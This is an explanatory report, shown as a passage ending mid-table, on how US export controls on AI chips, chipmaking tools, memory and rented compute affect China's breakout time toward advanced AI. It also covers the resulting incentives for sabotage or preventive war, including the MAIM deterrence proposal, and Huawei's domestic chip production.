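# US chip export controls, China's AI breakout time and the incentives for preventive action

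## What breakout time means and why an unequal one matters

The United States restricts the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines needed to make them. Chinese companies, above all the electronics firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, produce substitutes, but these are weaker and there are fewer of them. Supporters of the restrictions see them as a way to keep an American lead in a technology with military uses. A smaller group of writers on AI and international security worries that slowing China could also make conflict more likely. If a far more powerful AI system came within reach, the country with fewer chips would need longer to build it, and both governments would know that beforehand. The stronger one might see a chance to rush ahead, while the weaker one might see a reason to attack before the gap became permanent.

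These writers mostly have in mind superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which nobody has built. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they add that many people now expect this within a decade. Superintelligence might follow soon after, since AI that can do AI research could speed up its own improvement.

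The first country to develop very advanced AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, because the holder would have to reduce the damage from a rival's retaliation to a bearable level. The political scientist James Fearon goes further in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He expects that even very advanced AI would leave nuclear powers able to destroy one another. But Patell and Guest take seriously the possibility that a government could act on a fear that turns out to be wrong.

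### Compute and latent capacity

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips. A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. To train it, a developer feeds it text or other data, measures how far its output falls from the right answer, and adjusts the numbers slightly, over and over. Most of that work is multiplying large grids of numbers. AI chips, of which the American company Nvidia designs the best known, do thousands of multiplications at once, and developers link many chips so that they work as one machine. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 chips, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The study also reports expert estimates that the figure could reach millions by 2030.

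Countries still need chips after a model is trained. Every answer a model produces requires computation, so a country's chips limit how many copies of a system can run at once. Research also uses chips. The usual way to test a new training method is to train one model with it and another without it, so a laboratory that is short of chips tries fewer ideas. If AI systems come to do AI research themselves, the number of chips will largely determine the number of researchers, and a country with fewer chips will make discoveries more slowly.

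A state's latent capacity is the chips, data centres, chip factories, electricity and engineers that it could use to push for a far more powerful AI system but has not yet used for that purpose. Much of this capacity exists for ordinary commercial reasons. A data centre used to answer customers' questions this month could be used in a training run next month. So a state can build up latent capacity without deciding whether to pursue superintelligence, and its rivals will have trouble telling commercial growth from preparation. Breakout time is how long the state would need to build the system from that capacity once it decided to. A dash is an all-out push to build the system before rivals can respond.

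### Where the term comes from

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear diplomacy, particularly over Iran. There it means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Crisis Group, an organisation that works to prevent wars, puts that amount at 25 kilograms.

Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. Centrifuges raise that share, and at about 90 per cent the material is weapons-grade. Breakout time therefore depends on how much uranium a country holds, how far it has already enriched it, and how many centrifuges it can run. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited all three. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*, before the talks produced an agreement Iran was running more than 10,000 basic-model centrifuges and held enough low-enriched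 gas to yield, with further enrichment, material for half a dozen weapons. The deal allowed it 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment and 300 kilograms of gas at 3.67 per cent. That much gas contains roughly 200 kilograms of uranium and so about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, a third of what one bomb requires, so Iran would have had to start nearly from the beginning.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the 2015 nuclear deal would have kept Iran at least one year away from producing the uranium for a weapon, for at least ten years. That year was meant to give other governments time to notice and respond. Iran began expanding its enrichment again in 2019, and the time shrank. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and in late February 2026 they began a war that President Trump has long insisted was meant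 to stop Iran from building a bomb.

Iran's short breakout time helped to bring on an attack, whereas the worry about AI chips is that a long one might. The cases differ because the state limiting its rival's chips is itself racing to build superintelligence. The United States already had nuclear weapons and was not racing Iran to the first one, so it neither lost anything nor gained a new weapon by keeping Iran a year away from a bomb. Iran also agreed to its limits in return for relief from sanctions, but China has made no such bargain over chips.

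### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear breakout time has a fixed endpoint. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* puts it at the moment when a country has enough uranium gas for a bomb. The country must still turn the gas into metal, build the device and fit it to a missile. AI has no equivalent of the 25 kilograms. Nobody knows how many chips, running for how long, would produce superintelligence, or whether more chips alone would ever do it.

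Breakout time depends heavily on how much computing the job takes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 1.2 million chip-months, where a chip-month is the work one chip does in a month. A country with 100,000 chips finishes in 12 months, and a country with 50,000 finishes in 24. If the job takes ten times as much work, the times become 10 and 20 years, and the chips each side builds along the way will matter more than the ones it has now.

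Better algorithms also shorten breakout time. If someone publishes a method that does the same job with half the computation, the times in the first example fall to 6 and 12 months. The country with more chips is still twice as fast, but its lead shrinks from a year to six months. If that country had discovered the method and kept it secret, its lead would have grown to 18 months. An estimate of breakout time based on chip counts therefore depends partly on guesses about algorithms and how well laboratories keep secrets.

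Progress in AI may also speed itself up. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, proposes a pause in AI development modeled on the Iran deal. The second half of a bomb's uranium takes as much work as the first half, but a better AI model helps its makers build the next one, so the last stretch may go fastest. The proposal would therefore require an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years, in the hope that the real one will be at least a year. An estimate with that much room for error is a weak basis for either confidence or panic. The proposal would also tighten the permitted limits whenever someone leaked a more efficient method.

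A rival's chips are fairly visible, but what it does with them is harder to observe. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the largest clusters of chips as the easiest to detect, because of their size, power use and staff. But AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and tests of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. A foreign government might therefore have a decent idea of a rival's latent capacity but very little idea whether a dash had begun or succeeded.

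Inspectors can also lose track of nuclear material. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that they still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium. But before the strikes they had visited Iranian sites almost daily and knew what to measure. No inspectorate does this for AI, and it is not obvious what one would measure.

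### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed that states deter one another from a dash by threatening to sabotage it. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

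Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate this reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than others could counter them, and might undo nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not rely on its promises. A rival would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it succeed, and at present it probably could, because data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. They argue that a state that expects sabotage has less to gain from a dash for superintelligence and so does not start one.

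Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for rivals to intervene. Critics dispute this and other parts of their argument, including whether anyone would detect a dash for superintelligence in time. MAIM relies on sabotage before the danger matures, rather than on retaliation as nuclear deterrence does, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

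Besides deterrence, *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for controls on AI chips, chiefly to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. It also calls for chip factories in the United States, so that a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not cut off American supply.

These parts are hard to reconcile. MAIM has to work in both directions, with each side holding back because the other could stop its dash. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, states that this requires each side to be able to detect and sabotage a rival's dash before it succeeds. Roughly, D + S must be less than B, where D is the time to detect a dash, S the time to sabotage it and B the dasher's breakout time. Chip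 controls on China raise B for China but not for the United States, so they give Washington more time to stop a Chinese dash without giving Beijing more time to stop an American one.

That does not by itself weaken China's threat of sabotage, because hackers and missiles don't need many AI chips. But China loses its other possible response to an American dash, which is to start its own. In the earlier example, the two countries have breakout times of 12 and 24 months. If the slower one notices its rival's dash after 3 months and starts its own at once, it finishes in month 27, when the rival has had superintelligence to itself for 15 months. If both needed 12 months, the rival would have had it alone for only 3. A government that can nearly keep pace might choose to race, but one facing 15 months alone with a superior power has more reason to turn to sabotage, and to do so early, if it believes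 the larger claims about superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja come close to conceding this. They write that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing their best models. China's programme is far stronger than Russia's, but effective controls push it towards Russia's position.

The controls may also reduce tension. The longer China would need, the less Washington has to fear from a surprise, and the less reason it has to hurry or to attack Chinese facilities. A country with a year's lead has time to stop and test a dangerous system, which a country with a month's lead may feel it lacks. But Beijing would have to guess whether an American government would use its lead for testing or to finish first.

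### Preventive and pre-emptive action

Pre-emptive action responds to an attack that a state believes is imminent. Preventive action aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even though no attack is imminent. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller writes that a preventive attack could use cyberattacks or sabotage as well as military strikes, and could target chip factories, power supplies, AI models or researchers. He notes that pre-emptive war may be lawful but that purely preventive war usually is not.

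Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption and liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By Mueller's distinction both look more like prevention, since neither an unfinished bomb nor an unfinished AI system can yet do the harm that is feared. They would answer that a bid for superintelligence is already a bid for total dominance, so the danger begins with the bid. Even on that view, sabotaging a bid that China has detected differs from striking before any bid, because China expects never to catch up. A chip gap bears most directly on the second case, which is preventive by any definition.

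The argument that chip controls could lead to conflict has five steps, and each can fail. First, the controls must keep chips and chipmaking machines out of China. Second, China must end up with much less compute, even after smuggling, stockpiles and its own production. Third, the shortfall must lengthen China's breakout time by a margin that better software does not erase. Fourth, leaders must respond to the difference, either with fear of lasting domination in Beijing or with a sense in Washington that an opportunity will pass. Fifth, that fear or opportunity must outweigh the risks of acting, whether through an American dash, Chinese sabotage of American AI or a move on Taiwan. Outsiders can at least partly measure the first three. The last two depend on what leaders believe. Mueller raises the possibility that Beijing might be content to let the Americans get there first, collect what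 it can by espionage, and try to put the technology to better use, in which case the argument would fail.

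## How US export controls slow China's access to computing power

The controls can lengthen China's breakout time only if they keep computing power from reaching China. Besides finished chips, the United States has since October 2022 restricted the machines that make chips, the memory that goes into them and the foreign factories that could make them for Chinese designers. In November 2026 it also restricted renting chips in data centres abroad, but none of these restrictions is fully effective.

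A company that wants to sell a listed item to a listed country must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department. For the best chips going to China, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses unless the applicant has an unusually good case. A chip made abroad, for example in Taiwan, can also fall under American law if the factory used American software or machines to make it, and practically every advanced factory does.

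The stated purpose of the controls is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its 2023 rules aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make those that matter for military advantage. The December 2024 rules went further, aiming to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). The newest rule, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. It calls ordinary AI chips "Super Intelligence" chips throughout, but only because an executive order substituted that phrase for "artificial intelligence".

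The historian Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War* (2022), describes the 2022 decision as a judgement about AI in particular. Officials expected AI to matter a great deal to armies and intelligence services. The most capable systems needed enormous numbers of advanced chips, and the United States and its allies controlled the supply, so officials targeted chips. Chips are also easier to control than algorithms, which can be emailed abroad, because a large training cluster needs thousands of chips and only a few companies can make them.

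### Finished chips

The main measure BIS uses to decide which chips are too powerful to sell is total processing performance (TPP). The basic operation in AI is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. A chip's TPP is the peak number of these operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by two (because a multiplication and an addition count as two steps) and by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's H100 can do about 495 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China.

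TPP doesn't measure how quickly a chip fetches data from memory or exchanges data with other chips. Both affect a chip's performance in practice, and Nvidia repeatedly designed chips for China around whatever BIS was measuring at the time.

The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, blocked chips that had both a high TPP and fast data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but did arithmetic as fast as the chips they replaced. On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added a limit on performance relative to a chip's size. These changes blocked both products. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, about a seventh of the H100's, but its memory is faster, which helps when a trained model is answering questions.

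In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In practice this was a ban, and Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

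In the next reversal, on 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026 by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's competitor AMD, is under the TPP limit at 20,919, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed it at 36,000 or more.

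*Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) sets out the conditions on the licences. Sellers could ship to China no more than half of what they shipped to American customers, Chinese buyers had to screen their own users, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States. The United States also charged a 25 per cent tariff on chips that came through the country for this purpose.

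Few H200s reached mainland China, in large part because the Chinese government restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters figures in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That is about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" these products to China. She gave no reason, and the company has not said whether the halt is permanent.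 The H20 is also a Hopper chip, so in early December 2026 Nvidia was selling China neither the H20 nor the H200.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong make China's breakout time harder to estimate. The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export control purposes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This suggests that the chips have already cleared American licensing. If so, Beijing could add about 600,000 H100-equivalents to its latent capacity by changing its own policy.

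### Chipmaking tools

China would not need Nvidia if its own factories could make equally good chips in the same numbers. The main obstacle is lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths produce finer patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never allowed ASML to ship one to China.

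Chinese factories use the previous generation of lithography machines, which work with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres. The factories can still draw fairly fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, each time with part of the pattern, but every extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Huawei's AI chips this way, which reduces both the number it can produce and their quality.

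The October 2022 rules blocked exports of American tools to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the remaining equipment, introduced their own controls in 2023. In December 2024 BIS created eight new categories of controlled items, revised eight more and extended its controls to more foreign-made goods, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024) by the law firm Covington. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods.

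These controls came in stages, and Chinese companies stocked up before each one. China accounted for about half of ASML's sales of new machines in the first half of 2024. Chinese factories can also buy tools meant for older kinds of chip, which is still largely legal, and use some of those tools to make advanced chips. They can't get around the EUV controls in these ways, because nobody in China has an EUV machine to copy, divert or service. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the Global Times (2026) that domestic chip production was expanding but that the most advanced lithography machines remained a bottleneck.

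### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the wait by stacking memory chips next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Until December 2024, Chinese designers could buy HBM freely and put it in their own processors. BIS then restricted sales to China, including sales of HBM made in South Korea.

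The US began controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) more than two years after its first chip rules, which gave Chinese companies time to build a stockpile. HBM also still enters China inside AI processors such as the H200, which carries 141 gigabytes, because the control does not apply to memory already built into a processor. But the stockpile will run out, and a Chinese processor without HBM is a poor substitute for an Nvidia one, however fast it computes. The control is therefore a more serious barrier than its late arrival suggests.

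### Foundries abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia chips could design its own and pay a foundry abroad to make them. US rules forbid TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies without a licence. This is hard to enforce because a foundry receives design files and an explanation from the customer, who can lie or pass the chips on to another company. In 2024 investigators found a processor that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, inside one of Huawei's AI chips.

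The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required foundries to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless someone trustworthy showed otherwise. An approved packaging company, which assembles the finished product, could do this, for example, by attesting that the product contained fewer than 30 billion transistors.

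The November 2026 rule removes some of these ways out for designers based in China and certain other countries, or with owners there. These designers generally need approved or authorised status from the US government. The rule also affects companies with no connection to China. Israeli designers, for instance, cannot qualify as "authorised" and need separate approval, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

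### Rented compute

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without owning them by renting time in a Malaysian data centre, sending over its data and bringing back the trained model. In October 2023 BIS barred the export of advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not expressly mention renting. Separate BIS guidance on cloud computing had stated that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

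*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, has the fullest estimate of how much computing power China gets from rented chips. It estimates that they made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute that China could use to train the most advanced models, the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. The training share is higher because rented chips are in much larger clusters than domestic ones. In April, ChinaTalk put the overall share at more than a third. It has since built a new model of Chinese compute, so the drop may reflect the change in method more than a change in China, and the new figure could also be revised. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese laboratories used Blackwell chips for six leading models. No Chinese company can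 legally buy those chips, so the laboratories must have rented or smuggled them.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know the data centre provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent company is in one of those places. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as do 334 Blackwell B200s at about 36,000 each. These figures come from an article in the National Law Review (2026), and ChinaTalk rounds the limit to 760 H100s.

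That is small by the standards of a leading laboratory, but still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so the cluster had 32 million TPP, nearly three times the new limit. With 757 H800s, the same run would take about five months. A Chinese company could therefore still legally repeat the run on rented machines, but training a leading 2026 model that way would take years.

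Splitting a large cluster between neighbouring sites would not get around the rule, which counts linked data centres as one. Renting small amounts of computing power from several unconnected providers might, at least for experiments and for running finished models, but a single large training run needs chips that exchange data constantly.

Sellers must do most of the enforcement. A company that supplies servers must find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre will not answer, BIS presumes the seller knew about the forbidden use. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online retailers.

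The rule also doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips have never left the United States. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipments every month. In the same rule, BIS formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries and controlled the export of some AI models as well as chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and nothing replaced it for eighteen months.

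Companies may go to court over BIS's new claim that its 2023 wording always covered a data centre abroad if a Chinese company used more than half of its computing power. BIS has invited companies that read the wording differently to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "contestable". BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to regulate remote access. That support would make its claim about the 2023 wording harder to defend in court.

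Even before the rule, rented chips were less useful to China for a breakout than their number suggests. They are in other countries, where an operator can cut off a customer and American officials can press the operator to do it. A breakout attempt using rented chips would depend on the United States not noticing. For ordinary commercial work, though, rented chips are as good as chips in China. So the rule probably slows Chinese laboratories' everyday progress more than it reduces the computing power China could count on in a crisis.

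China's commerce ministry objected on 17 November that the rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Washington cannot easily switch off smuggled chips once they are in a Chinese data centre, and nobody knows how many there are. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long played down the problem, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* (2026). He said the diversion happened far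 down the supply chain, with his "customer's customer's customer".

The case that brought him there concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in South-East Asia, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. American authorities opened an investigation in 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the following month, according to a joint statement by the two departments involved, reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department did not add the company to the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

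Reports emerged of a relationship between Huang and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied on his behalf, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Huang testified that he gave her no confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. Beijing calls the suspicions baseless, and in November the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion about them.

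The government also has not established that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the Entity List rule refers to a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place. Megaspeed says it complies with American rules. One of the six other companies added to the list is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which calls its inclusion a mistake.

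The scandal probably explains the timing of the remote-access rule better than any change in the threat. Advocates had wanted such a rule for a year. On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it was nearly ready and might help the department answer its critics. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, one of those critics, reportedly accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to tighten the controls. When BIS released the rule a few days later, its press release made the unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

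Members of both parties supported tighter controls at the hearings. On 1 December Huang answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. At the Senate hearing two days later the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, complained of smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December. Huang told senators that Nvidia had created a board committee on export controls and was using new software, Fleet Intelligence, to detect smuggling.

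Trump has rejected the criticism of the Commerce Department, which now has to enforce the new rule. BIS expects the rule to bring only about a hundred extra licence applications a year, and officials will judge each one individually. For the five newly controlled countries, they will weigh American national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are and how much it cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). The rule lists no such factors for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

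## How many AI chips China can make itself

Domestic chips are the most dependable part of China's latent capacity because the US can't take them back once they are made, whereas it can refuse a licence for an Nvidia chip or press a Malaysian data centre to drop a customer. Most are Ascends, which Huawei designs and SMIC increasingly makes. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of what it expects Nvidia to ship in the same year. A shortage of memory currently limits Huawei's output more than SMIC's manufacturing does.

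### From wafer to working die

A chip factory prints the same design many times on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cuts it into rectangles called dies. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. New generations of chips seldom use less silicon, and Epoch attributes the reduction to yield, the share of dies that work. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, which Huawei obtained through Sophgo, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

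Flaws fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. If there are D flaws per square millimetre, a die of area A has no flaws with probability e^(−D×A). As an illustration, Epoch assumes that 70 per cent of Huawei's phone chips, which measure 137 square millimetres, work. That implies about one flaw per 380 square millimetres, and so a yield of 18 per cent for a die the size of the 910C's and 35 per cent for one the size of the 950's. A wafer also holds about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so it produces more than three times as many working ones. The 70 per cent is an assumption because SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes them as substantially lower than TSMC's but gives no number.

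Without EUV machines, SMIC has to use several exposures to print each of its finest layers. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects SMIC to remain about a factor of two behind through 2030.

SMIC seems to have enough wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In the report's baseline scenario, Huawei's Ascend AI chips need at most 20,000 of those. SMIC's reported total capacity, 1.12 million wafers a month according to the Global Times, is a poor guide to AI chip production because it is measured in smaller, eight-inch wafers and is mostly for older kinds of chip. On SemiAnalysis's estimate,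 only about an eighth of it is advanced.

Production is also slow. JP Morgan analysts, cited in 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, estimate that it takes about six months to turn a blank wafer into a finished die and two more for packaging and assembly. If a chipmaker decided in January to increase production, the extra chips would reach data centres in September at the earliest.

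### Memory

Chinese companies had accumulated about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted exports of it in December 2024. Epoch assumes that 80 per cent went to Huawei, which used much of the stockpile in 2025 and will probably finish it in 2026. After that, Huawei has to rely on smugglers, on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and on a smaller company called XMC. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT was devoting 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch allows five months for a memory wafer to become part of a finished Ascend chip, so much of the 2026 expansion will not increase Ascend production until 2027.

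The shortage explains the odd mixture of chips that Huawei is making in 2026. Epoch's median estimate consists of:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, which uses a slower kind of memory
- 430,000 of the older 910C, using the last of the stockpile and memory that smugglers brought in during 2025
- 240,000 of the 950DT with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 of the 950DT with smuggled HBM

Fewer than one in six Ascends will contain Chinese-made HBM. The Ascend 950PR is designed for reading a user's question, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT is designed for writing the answer, which takes much more memory traffic. Huawei says both chips use its own HBM, according to Converge Digest. Epoch doubts this for the 950PR because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the dies for HBM. It suspects the memory is closer to the kind used in phones.

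A price rise supports the idea that memory or some other component is scarce. In September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, blaming tight component supply.

Nobody has a good figure for smuggled HBM. Epoch infers one from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result "highly speculative". Epoch also estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make only about 11 million H100-equivalents that year, roughly 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

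### Packaging and the roadmap

Packaging joins the dies and the memory on a base with very fine wiring. Chinese companies have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades and are good at it, but Huawei will soon need much more from them. Huawei has promised to double computing power with each Ascend generation. The 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, and the process Epoch expects for the 970 packs transistors only 20 per cent more densely, so nearly all the improvement must come from putting more silicon into each package. Bigger packages can fail in more ways, and each failure wastes more good dies and scarce memory.

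The table compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. An asterisk marks a figure based on Huawei's statements. The marked figures for the 960 and 970 are promises, which Converge Digest and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* reported in 2025. The release dates include the changes in The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. TPP, the measure the export rules use, is calculated here from each chip's peak speed.

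| Chip | TPP | Power in H100s | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 0.8 | 128 | 3.2 | early 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000* | 0.5* | 128* | 1.6* | early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000* | 0.5* | 144* | 4* | late 2026* |
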